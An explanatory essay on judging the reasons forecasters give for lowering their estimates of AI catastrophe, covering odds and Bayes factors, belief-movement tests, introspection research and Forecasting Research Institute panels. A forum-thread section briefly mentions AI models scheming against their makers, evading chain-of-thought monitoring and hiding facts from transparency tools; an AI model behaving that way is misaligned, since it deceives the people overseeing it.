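# Testing the reasons forecasters and researchers give for lowering their AI risk estimates

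## How to measure a change in a probability estimate

P(doom) is informal shorthand for a person's probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe. The programmer Tim Tyler appears to have used the term first, in a 2009 comment on an online forum, and for years only AI researchers and a small community interested in reasoning and probability used it. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and well-known computer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to speak publicly about the danger. Many forecasters and researchers have since published their own estimates. Some later published a lower estimate, or said they had become more hopeful, and explained why. Judging those explanations requires some knowledge of the people involved and some arithmetic.

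### What the number covers

P(doom) has no standard definition. Some people use it to mean human extinction, while others include a takeover by AI systems that leaves people alive, or any permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. Two people with the same expectations about the future can therefore publish very different numbers. Estimates also cover different time horizons (by 2030, by 2100, or ever), and some assume that very capable AI gets built, while others include the chance that nobody builds it.

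A risk estimate depends on whether it assumes that advanced AI will be built. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that people would develop the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. If all of the risk comes from such systems, his probability of catastrophe given that they exist was 5/65, or about 7.7%. The 5% and the 7.7% express the same opinion. Suppose he had then decided that AI would arrive more slowly, and had cut the 65% to 50%. His overall estimate would have dropped to about 3.8%, even though he thought the technology was just as dangerous as before. So before asking why someone's estimate fell, it's worth checking that the earlier and later numbers measure the same thing.

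### Odds and Bayes factors

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Odds are the natural unit for measuring a change of mind because evidence acts on them by simple multiplication:

new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a government passes a strict AI safety law, and a forecaster thinks it had a 25% chance of passing if the world is headed for catastrophe and a 60% chance if it isn't. The Bayes factor is 0.25/0.60, or about 0.42, so the forecaster's odds of catastrophe fall by a factor of 2.4.

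Percentage points don't show how much evidence a change requires. In 2023 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his estimate from 85% to 70%. In a September 2025 post, a forum user reported going from 5% to 1%. Kokotajlo's change is nearly four times as large in percentage points, but the factor by which his odds fell is less than half as large. The other two rows in the table are invented examples, which show that the same 15-point fall can require quite different amounts of evidence.

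| Change | Fall in points | Odds before | Odds after | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% to 70% | 15 | 5.67 | 2.33 | 2.4 |
| 50% to 35% | 15 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| 20% to 5% | 15 | 0.25 | 0.053 | 4.8 |
| 5% to 1% | 4 | 0.053 | 0.010 | 5.2 |

Someone who goes from 5% to 1% needs evidence about five times as likely in safe worlds as in doomed ones. That is a lot to ask of, say, a year of encouraging news about chatbots. (Points remain the right unit for a different purpose. A fall from 85% to 70% removes far more expected harm than a fall from 5% to 1%, and that is what matters to someone deciding how much to spend on safety.)

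*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) combined a controlled experiment with data from betting and financial markets, and found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. News about AI consists mostly of weak signals, such as a good test result or a reassuring interview. If the finding carries over to AI risk estimates, forecasters and researchers are more likely to overreact to this news than to underreact.

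### Several reasons at once

Most people who explain a lower estimate give more than one reason. If the reasons are independent, their Bayes factors multiply, so several modest reasons can support a large change. For example, three reasons that each halve the odds together divide them by eight, which lowers a 20% estimate to about 3%.

Independence here means that seeing the first piece of evidence doesn't make the second more likely, either within the worlds that end in catastrophe or within the worlds that don't. Reasons for optimism about AI often fail this condition. Suppose, as an invented example, that "language models turned out to follow instructions well" and "AI companies report that their safety training works" each have a 40% chance of being true in doomed worlds and an 80% chance in safe ones. Either one alone halves the odds of catastrophe. But a model that follows instructions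 well will usually also look good in a company's report on its safety training. Once the first fact is known, the second might have an 85% chance in doomed worlds and a 90% chance in safe ones, for a Bayes factor of 0.94, which barely changes the odds.

If the starting estimate is 20%, multiplying the factors for the two reasons as if they were independent lowers it to 5.9%, while using the correct factor for the second lowers it to only 10.6%. The difference comes from double counting, which means treating two reasons as independent when one already contains the other. Two dependent reasons can also be stronger evidence together than multiplying their separate factors would suggest, but overlap seems the more likely problem when one person lists several reasons to feel better about one technology.

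The same problem arises with other people's opinions. If three colleagues lowered their estimates after reading the same paper, someone who has also read it should not count the paper and then count each colleague's opinion at full weight.

### Why only surprises justify a change

Probability theory also requires a rational person's estimate today to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, each weighted by its probability. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) derive this from the law of total probability in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*. They note that the idea has a long history in statistics and philosophy, where a quantity that behaves this way is called a martingale.

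They illustrate it with a coin. An analyst initially gives a 50% probability to each of two hypotheses: the coin is fair, or it has some unknown bias, with every degree of bias equally likely. Five heads in a row raise the probability of the second hypothesis to 84%. A sixth toss has an 80% chance of landing heads, which would raise that probability to 90%, and a 20% chance of landing tails, which would lower it to 60%. Weighted by their chances, the 6-point gain and the 24-point loss cancel, so the average is still 84%, even though the analyst can predict the direction of the next change fairly well.

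News that somebody fully expected is no reason to change an estimate when it arrives, because the earlier estimate already took it into account. News that a person partly expected justifies a smaller change than a complete surprise would. Suppose someone with a risk estimate of 20% thought it 80% likely that the next generation of AI models would behave well. The models do behave well, and the person drops to 10%. For that to be coherent, bad behaviour would have had to raise the estimate to 60%, because 0.8 × 10% plus 0.2 × 60% makes 20%. Very few people publish in advance the estimate they would hold after bad behaviour, but it is useful to ask for. Someone who would have stayed at about 20% after bad behaviour was not justified in halving the estimate after good behaviour.

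The averaging rule also limits how confidently anyone can expect a large change. A coherent forecaster can give at most a 50% chance that their probability for something will ever double, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever grow tenfold. Applied to the probability that things go well, the rule limits falls in p(doom), and the limit is stricter for large falls from high estimates than for falls from low ones. A person who goes from 80% to 60% has doubled their probability of a good outcome, from 20% to 40%, so they could coherently have given a change this large at most a 50% chance beforehand. A person who goes from 20% to 10% has raised their probability of a good outcome only from 80% to 90%, and could have given that up to an 89% chance.

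The rule applies only to somebody who has already thought through every possibility and given each a probability. Metodiev and colleagues point out that if an analyst finds cause to revise merely by considering the possible results, the original model was faulty or incomplete. Human estimates of AI risk are almost always incomplete in this sense. A person may lower a number because they noticed a mistake or met an argument they had never considered, and such a correction can be reasonable even if nothing has happened in the world to prompt it. But the honest explanation is then that the earlier number was wrong, not that the evidence has improved.

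### When a steady drift is a warning sign

Carlsmith argued in 2023 that predictable movement in an estimate is often fine, so an estimate that falls year after year is not necessarily suspicious. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should be 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will raise their estimate to 100%, which is balanced by the small chance that it will fall to zero. More generally, people should usually expect evidence to move them towards what they already believe. Someone who puts AI catastrophe at 5% should therefore mostly expect their estimate to decline over time. A slow decline would be surprising for someone at 85%, who should mostly expect to become more worried.

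The passing of time can explain a small decline. If someone gives a 20% chance of catastrophe within 25 years, with the risk spread evenly over the period, one year without a catastrophe lowers the estimate to 19.3%, and three years lower it to 17.8%. The first three years should lower it even less if this person believes that most of the danger lies late in the period, when AI is far more capable.

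Some people should even expect their estimates to rise first. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with an example about a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down will say so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being large enough to kill. The risk of death is 8% now. If no sign appears, as is likely, the risk rises to 10%, even though the passenger will probably survive. Many people hold a similar view about AI. They think very capable systems will probably arrive, and that there is a smaller chance these systems prove disastrous. For them, a year of rapid progress on schedule is like passing the one-mile point without seeing a sign, and it should raise their estimate slightly. To lower their estimate over the same year, they would need evidence that capable systems are safer than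 they had thought.

Carlsmith worries mainly about gut feeling. He imagines somebody who is 80% sure that a future model will be frighteningly capable, and who would put the probability of doom at 50% after meeting such a model and at 10% otherwise. Those figures imply an estimate of 42% today. But the person says 10% while the model is still abstract, then jumps to 50% when it arrives as predicted. The estimate jumps because the prediction has become vivid, even though nothing surprising has happened. Carlsmith notes that familiarity can have the opposite effect, since a long-feared ability may seem harmless once it is part of everyday life. Somebody who always expected polite and useful chatbots, and who feels calmer after a year of using one, may be making that version of the mistake.

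He accepts that people can have good reason to change their estimates. He more than doubled his own 5% estimate soon after publishing it, and he allows that he may simply have been wrong the first time. He also thinks a person's later, calmer judgment deserves consideration because the person has seen more by then. A decline alone therefore shows little, but repeated movement in one direction is a warning sign when it comes in response to events the person had already forecast.

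### A test for too much movement

Carlsmith's questions require knowing what a person expected. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that needs only the sequence of estimates. It defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in the estimate, and uncertainty as p(1−p), which is highest (0.25) at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational person, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so people who keep changing their estimates should, on average, become more certain.

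The proof is one line of algebra. For a single change from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p−1)(p−q). The average of q must equal p, by the rule about expected estimates, so this difference averages zero.

For example, suppose you toss a fair coin twice. The probability of two heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is a tail, the estimate drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it is a head, the estimate rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

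Here is an invented series for a forecaster who publishes a p(doom) five times.

| Estimate | Change | Squared change | p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | | | 0.2100 |
| 45% | +0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.2475 |
| 25% | −0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.1875 |
| 40% | +0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.2400 |
| 20% | −0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.1600 |

The movement is 0.125 and the fall in uncertainty is 0.05, so this forecaster moved two and a half times as much as we would expect from the fall in uncertainty. A single drop from 30% to 20% would have produced the same fall in uncertainty with a movement of only 0.01.

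One series can't show that the forecaster overreacts to news unless its movement is extreme, because the equality holds only on average, and a perfectly rational person can meet news that points one way and then the other. Augenblick and Rabin calculate how extreme the movement must be to count as strong evidence. For a person who starts at 50% and whose question eventually gets settled, their simplest argument gives a threshold of 5 for total movement, because if movement exceeded 5 more than 5% of the time, its average would exceed 0.25, which is all of the initial uncertainty. A sharper argument lowers the threshold to 2.69, and numerical work suggests the true value is near 1.31. Even reaching 1.31 would take about 33 swings of 20 points each, and no one publishes their p(doom) that often.

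Very small movement in a single series of estimates doesn't show that the forecaster made an error. If a politician will win unless he commits a gaffe, and he commits none, an observer can correctly move from 50% to near certainty in tiny steps. The test also mainly detects shifts towards 50%, so a fall from 80% to 60% adds to measured excess movement, while a fall from 20% to 10% subtracts from it. A change that starts at exactly 50% has no effect on the measure, whatever its cause.

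Luck averages out over many paths. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 estimates that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20%. Chance is unlikely to explain this result, because the excess was partly a personal trait. Forecasters who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71 among those who made an above-average number of estimates.

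Published estimates of AI risk fall well short of such a dataset. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 before relying on the usual statistical approximation, which would take 75 separate changes of 20 percentage points. A group of people chosen because their estimates fell will also show a downward trend even if they all reasoned perfectly, because the group excludes people whose estimates rose. The useful evidence in an individual case is therefore what the person expected beforehand and what they learned.

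### Three separate questions

Suppose a researcher lowers their estimate of the probability of doom from 20% to 10% and says they did so because new models follow instructions well. We can check the record for what the researcher said, including what they meant by "doom" each time and whether they gave this reason when they changed the estimate or only in a later interview.

Another question is what caused the change, meaning the factor without which the estimate would have stayed at 20%. The cause may well be the behaviour of the models. It may also be that two respected colleagues had just lowered their own estimates, or that the researcher was feeling better after a gloomy year.

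Lowering an estimate from 20% to 10% divides the odds by 2.25. To justify that change, the models' good behaviour must have been 2.25 times as likely in safe worlds as in doomed ones, given everything the researcher already knew. Whether the behaviour meets this test is a separate question from whether the researcher is sincere in citing it and whether it caused the change. A researcher could sincerely and correctly cite the behaviour as the cause even though it was far too weak as evidence to support the change, particularly if they had expected it all along. A researcher whose real motive was relief might also find a reason afterwards that was strong enough to justify the new number.

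## How stated reasons can differ from real ones, and how to check

People who explain a change of mind can sincerely name a cause that had no effect on them. Psychologists know this from experiments in which they give a piece of information to one group and withhold it from a similar group. The difference between the groups' answers shows how much the information mattered, and the researchers can compare that with how much the participants think it affected them.

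### Experiments in which people named the wrong cause

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe several experiments of this kind. In one, they set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked directly.

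In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words that the researchers expected to influence their later answers. A student who had learned the pair "ocean" and "moon", for example, was more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cases, the share of students giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

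People also credit things that made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission changed the average rating of the scene's emotional impact by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale, yet 86% of the students who read the description said it made the scene more powerful.

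A forecaster who says that a new safety result lowered their estimate of AI risk could be making the same mistake. As with the students and the crib, the result is a sensible reason to respond differently, and the forecaster remembers reading it before settling on the new number.

A 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier suggests that people can credit a plausible explanation instead of the true one. Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to swing one of them, and Maier hinted at this by setting a cord in motion. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of the people who solved the problem said the hint had helped. Some participants had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped.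 People who follow AI closely always have several good arguments they could cite, even when something else changed their minds.

### Why a plausible reason is weak evidence

Nisbett and Wilson think that people who explain their own judgments mostly infer a plausible cause and mistake that inference for a memory. If so, an outsider who didn't witness the judgments should be able to guess people's explanations for them.

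Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction. Participants read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how much such details would affect their own judgments. In the table, a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

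| Quality rated | Participants' explanations and the true effects | Participants' explanations and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants explained their intelligence ratings very accurately, but so did the outsiders, whose guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects. It is common knowledge that academic credentials make a person seem intelligent. For the other three qualities, common knowledge was unreliable, and the participants did no better than the outsiders. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even a correct explanation doesn't prove self-knowledge unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

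"Alignment research went better than I expected" is what an informed outsider would guess if told that somebody's p(doom) had fallen. It may well be true, but hearing the person say it adds little evidence beyond that guess. An explanation that nobody would have predicted is more informative. If a forecaster says that they found a mistake in row 14 of a spreadsheet and that correcting it lowered the total from 12% to 7%, they are almost certainly drawing on memory.

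The fluency of an explanation isn't a good sign of its accuracy. In experiments on choice blindness, Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected. People missed most of the swaps and explained choices they had never made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had.

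People may not even notice that their opinions have changed. In a 1970 study that Nisbett and Wilson discuss, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had students write essays against their own views, which shifted the students' opinions towards the essays. When asked to recall what they had thought a week earlier, the students reported their new opinions. A control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately. A dated record of last year's estimate is therefore more reliable than the forecaster's memory of it.

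### The defence of self-reports

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) argues that most of these errors come from asking the wrong question or asking it too late. On this account, people can report whatever they were paying attention to if it is still in short-term memory or they can recall it later. A shopper comparing stockings never thinks about their position, so a question about position can only produce a guess. Nisbett and Wilson also asked some questions that no participant could answer from memory. A student who read the full scene from *Rabbit, Run* never read the shorter version, so they couldn't remember how the two compared.

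Reports are far more accurate when people describe their thinking as it happens. Ericsson and Simon cite a 1963 study by Don Dulany and Daniel O'Connell in which people stated a rule for sorting cards and then placed each card. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card where they had said they would. Reports given afterwards can also be accurate if the question is specific. In a 1970 study, people described what they had based their responses on, and their descriptions fitted more than 90% of those responses.

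People can describe how they sorted cards by an explicit rule much more easily than how they formed a belief about AI over months of reading and conversation. Still, the defence helps rank explanations by how much to trust them. A note written on the day of the change, saying what the person had just read and which assumption they revised, deserves considerable trust. An answer given a year later to an interviewer who asks "Why are you more optimistic now?" deserves less, because the question prompts the person to construct a summary.

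Other psychologists object that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes people supposedly can't report, and that several of the experiments relied on inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalysed the study of the would-be counsellor, they found clear evidence that participants did have access to their own thinking. That puts the near-zero correlations in the table in doubt, though it doesn't affect the stocking experiment.

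Nisbett and Wilson concede that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they were bad at predicting which influences would work. They also accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that people may often have named a real cause while missing another. A student who explained answering "Tide" by saying their mother used it may have been right, even if they would have given a different answer without the word pair. Similarly, someone may have had good arguments for a lower AI risk estimate for a year, but lowered it only when a friend did. Both the arguments and the friend were causes, because the estimate would have stayed the same if either had been missing, but the person is likely to mention only the arguments.

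The two sides largely agree about when to believe people. Nisbett and Wilson expect accurate explanations when the real influence was noticeable and plausible and there were few other plausible candidates, or when people learned explicit rules for making a judgment. Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists can say with at least some accuracy how heavily they weigh different indicators. A forecaster who multiplies several written probabilities, as Carlsmith did, is in a similar position and can say exactly which one changed, though the reason it changed may be no clearer. Someone who publishes only an overall number has much less basis for explaining a change.

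### Mood

Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky showed in 1983 that mood affects estimates of risk. People who had read a short newspaper-style report of a tragic event gave higher estimates of how often many other bad things happen. The increase was as large for risks unrelated to the story as for similar ones. A report of a happy event lowered the estimates for all the risks.

Mood affects estimates of unrelated risks, so comparing those estimates is one way to check for its influence. If somebody's estimate of AI catastrophe fell because they were happier, their estimates for nuclear war and pandemics should have fallen too. If only the AI estimate fell, a good mood is a less likely explanation. The check can mislead, since a peace treaty would also lower several estimates at once, for good reason. It also won't detect feelings about AI alone, such as affection for a particular chatbot.

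Feelings of that narrower kind can distort how people judge evidence. Nisbett and Wilson filmed two interviews with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one and cold and rigid in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students in the second group said these features had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had made the features irritating. Similarly, someone could judge the evidence for a chatbot's safety generously because they enjoy working with it, then cite that evidence as the reason they feel reassured.

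### Other people's estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 people factual questions with numerical answers, and let some of them see other participants' answers before revising their own. The estimates moved closer together and people grew more confident as the others came to agree with them, but the group as a whole became no more accurate. Later theoretical work suggests that seeing other people's answers can help or harm a group depending on how accurate and how varied its estimates were to begin with.

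Lowering an estimate because well-informed colleagues have lowered theirs can be reasonable, and some forecasters openly treat their peers' opinions as a crux. This influence is a problem when people don't notice it, or when they report it as independent evidence about AI. Bibb Latané and John Darley found in many experiments that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present. They asked participants in every way they could think of whether the other witnesses had affected them, and the participants kept saying no.

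People are no better at judging how much they rely on someone else's number. Nisbett and Wilson report an experiment in which 60 students predicted the average behaviour of a group after learning how one member had behaved. The example influenced some of the students' predictions heavily and others not at all, but in every case the students said they had relied on it moderately. So a forecaster's statement that they gave other people's estimates "some weight" is very weak evidence of how much weight they gave them.

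The fall in AI risk estimates during the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is unusually well documented. Experts and superforecasters (people with top records in short-range forecasting tournaments) debated catastrophic risks online, with cash prizes for explanations their teammates found useful. By the end of the tournament, the AI experts' estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 had fallen from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' estimate had fallen from 0.5% to 0.38%. The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, described the results in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

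Karger doesn't claim to know why the experts' estimate fell. Persuasion may have lowered it, or news from outside the tournament, where people were paying more attention to AI safety at the time. He also warns against relying on the statistical significance of the change, because forecasts from people who debate each other aren't independent. The organisers couldn't separate the possible causes even with private estimates from before the debate and the participants' written arguments, which is far more evidence than is usually available for a single forecaster.

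### The format of the question

The institute also put the tournament's questions to several hundred members of the public recruited online. Their median estimates were a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause. Both medians lay between the superforecasters' and the experts'. The researchers then showed the same people eight or ten examples of unlikely events with their true probabilities, and asked again. The median for AI dropped to 1 in 30 million and the median for any cause to 1 in 15 million.

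The AI estimate had fallen by a factor of 600,000, although nobody had learned anything about AI. The new numbers aren't obviously better than the old ones. When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list of examples, several people chose the lowest one that remained. Karger thinks these people may be badly calibrated, or may be trying to say that the risk is very low. As of the 2024 interview, the institute hadn't run the same test with superforecasters or experts.

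People who have thought about AI risk for years probably have firmer estimates than an online sample does, but expertise in a neighbouring field doesn't guarantee firm estimates. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had told an interviewer she was an optimist about the chance of AI causing human extinction, then put it at about 15%. Rodriguez and Harris also report Karger's view that people often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. If so, small estimates are especially easy to change without any change in belief, and someone who goes from 5% to 1% may simply mean "unlikely" both times.

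### Seven checks for an individual case

The published record can make a forecaster's stated reason more or less believable, though nobody can observe what the forecaster would have estimated without the event they cite. The following questions apply to any case.

1. *Did the event come before the change?* A paper published in June can't explain an estimate that fell in March. This check requires dates for both, and it is easy to pass, because almost everything that happened in the preceding year came before the change.

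2. *Was it a surprise?* An event that the person already expected was priced in and justifies little or no change. What matters is what this person expected, so an earlier forecast or blog post is better evidence than the general mood of the time.

3. *Is the size right?* The stated reason should have a Bayes factor large enough to produce the new estimate. If it doesn't, either the person overreacted or something else contributed. Nisbett and Wilson note that people tend to look for large causes of large effects. Insomniacs, for example, blamed stress or neurosis for their sleeplessness and overlooked overheated rooms. Somebody explaining a large fall in their p(doom) may likewise pass over several small influences in favour of one impressive argument.

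4. *Did others with the same evidence move the same way?* Other informed people are the closest available thing to a control group. If a public result really was strong evidence of safety, most of those who read it should have lowered their estimates at least a little. They may have had good reason not to, if they had expected the result or thought the danger lay elsewhere. Agreement is also less impressive when the people involved read each other's posts.

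5. *Did the definition change?* In the 2022 tournament, experts gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and a 20% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. An expert who answered the second question one year and the first question the next would appear to have cut their odds almost fourfold. A new time horizon or answer format can have the same effect.

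6. *Did the estimate reverse when the reason failed?* If a reason was holding an estimate down, the estimate should rise when the reason turns out to be false. This comes closest to the psychologists' method of removing a cause to see what happens. It isn't conclusive, because other good news may have arrived in the meantime.

7. *Had the person said beforehand what would move them?* A reason that somebody named before the event can't be one they found afterwards to defend a new number.

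Suppose that in January a researcher puts AI risk at 20% and the chance that her government will pass a strict AI safety law at 70%. The law passes in May, and in June she lowers her risk estimate to 10% and cites the law. The timing fits her explanation, but she already thought the law would probably pass. By the averaging rule, halving her estimate made sense only if she would have raised it to about 43% had the law failed. In September a court strikes the law down, and she stays at 10%. If she has no new reason for optimism, the law probably wasn't keeping her estimate low.

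The surprise and size checks mainly test whether a reason justified the change, and the timing and reversal checks mainly test whether it caused the change. If the researcher had gone straight back to 20% in September, that would have been good evidence that the law had changed her estimate.

### Saying in advance what would change an estimate

Few people publish what would make them lower their p(doom), but some participants in a 2024 forum thread, *People with p(doom) > 50%*, did. The thread's question was whether any concrete technical achievement with current or near-future models would bring their estimates below 25%. Someone just above 50% would have to divide their odds by at least three to get there.

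One commenter, who had worked on a safety research agenda at OpenAI the year before, gave an unusually complete answer. He expected politics to change his estimate the most. Decent regulation and international coordination, such as a joint international project to build advanced AI combined with a ban on rogue projects, could lower it from just above 50% to below 10%, which would divide the odds by at least nine.

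He also named technical results that would probably bring his estimate below 25%. One concerned chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. Researchers would have to test models that were trained in a particular way and were on a path to human-level AI, and show that these models couldn't scheme (secretly work against their makers) without getting caught. Another was a method for training a model to judge whether sentences are true, reliable enough that researchers could use it to train a second system that never says anything it believes to be false.

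These conditions are useful because they are demanding. A chatbot that politely follows instructions meets none of them, so if the commenter later lowered his estimate because new models were polite, a reader could point out that he had asked for something much stronger. If researchers achieved the chain-of-thought result and his estimate fell below 25%, his explanation would be far more credible than one he first gave afterward.

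Another participant replied that the chain-of-thought result was quite likely to happen by default. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 50% and the chance of a result at more than 67% can't coherently plan to drop to 25% when the result arrives. Their current estimate should equal the average of their two possible later estimates, weighted by likelihood, and even a 100% estimate after a failure would leave that average below 50%. The original commenter, who wrote of someone "magically" completing the research, could still find the result very surprising.

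The other answers in the thread show how differently two people can interpret the same evidence. One participant placed most of the danger in the transition to superintelligence, and expected many methods to look promising on weaker systems and then fail. Someone with that view has already allowed for encouraging results with today's models. Another worried mainly about what people would do with AI that obeys them. He listed a complete failure of efforts to make AI controllable among the three things that would together bring his estimate down to about 50%, so he would see a model that accepts correction easily as bad news.

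An advance statement also has to be clear enough for somebody to check. One participant said it would be enough for him to have a transparency method that reliably reveals the worst facts about a model even when the model is trying to hide them. Another asked whether the method only had to exist, or whether people also needed good reason to believe it worked. Researchers could have such a method without knowing that it works, and only knowing this would justify a lower estimate.

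Advance statements can still be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson found that people are about as bad at predicting what will influence them as they are at explaining it afterwards. A person may also lower an estimate partly to keep a public promise, which would make the promise itself one of the causes.

The commenter's answer would have been more useful if it had included a probability for each result and a date. Suppose somebody at 50% would drop to 25% if a particular safety method worked by the end of 2027, and gives that a 30% chance. If the method hasn't worked by then, their estimate should rise to about 61%. Without a date, the method's absence never becomes a reason to raise the estimate, so the estimate can only go down.

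## A 2023 expert panel: from 25% to 20%

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and asked them to work out why. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. Over the two months, the median estimate of the 11 "concerned" participants fell from 25% to 20%, while that of the 11 "sceptics" rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The institute's March 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, records the reasons participants gave for changing their estimates.

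### The participants and the question

The sceptics had all taken part in the institute's 2022 tournament, where each put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field well. The organisers expected each of them to give an estimate above 10%. They began their search for these participants with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

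Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. They read background material, wrote forecasts and argued on a private online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both tried to summarise the other's position. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group would have, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why the gap stayed so wide.

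The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the human population stays below 1 million. The collapse had to begin before 2100 and last at least a million years.

This definition is narrow, so the panel's 20% is an estimate of something close to extinction. If AI systems seized power but left a hundred million people alive in a working economy, that would not count. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary objected that the definition covered only about a quarter of the catastrophic AI takeovers he expected. The organisers also asked about a less extreme disaster, in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median estimate for that was 32% among the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics.

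### What a fall in the median means

A median is the middle estimate, so it can change even if the person who gave it doesn't change their mind. Suppose five people give 5%, 10%, 25%, 40% and 60%. If the person at 60% lowers their estimate to 20%, the median falls from 25% to 20%. If instead the people at 40% and 60% lower theirs to 26% and 30%, the median stays at 25% despite two large changes.

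In the actual panel, six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates and the other five ended where they started. The group's mean fell from 28.4% to 23.8%, which is a total drop of about 51 percentage points across the 11 people. One participant who went from 60% to 30% accounted for 30 of those points. Another went from 25% to 20%, as the median did, but the other reductions ranged from smaller to much larger.

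The sceptics' figures show even more clearly that a group's median can hide how its members changed their estimates. Their median rose slightly, as if they had moved towards the concerned group, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Five of them raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one other apparent rise only corrected a typing error.

Six falls and no rises among the concerned participants is less surprising than it may look. If the changes were independent and equally likely to go either way, all six would go in the same direction about once in 32 times. But these people were following the same news and reading each other's posts, so their changes weren't independent. And, as Carlsmith argued, people who start well below 50% should mostly expect their estimates to fall.

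### Six people and their reasons

GPT-4 had just come out when the project began, and politicians and the public were starting to react. Three of the six participants credited that reaction for their lower estimates. (Daniel Kokotajlo gave a similar reason for his own change that year.)

| Change | Odds divided by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 30% | 3.5 | Public attention, including a statement by leading figures, made coordination or a slowdown more likely |
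| 25% to 20% | 1.3 | The relevant people took the risk even more seriously than expected |
| 21% to 18% | 1.2 | Regulation that reduces risk now seemed somewhat likely, at least in the EU and the US |

These three describe rather different changes of mind, although Rosenberg and colleagues group them together. The participant who went from 25% to 20% compared the news with an earlier expectation, which had been "fairly high", and counted only the part of the news that exceeded it. That is the right way to treat partly expected news, and the reason is strong enough to justify such a modest change. If this participant had given the favourable reaction a 70% chance, for example, the averaging rule would have required a rise to about 37% if the reaction had not come. Someone who thinks that government responses matter a great deal could well have believed the risk would be that high without one.

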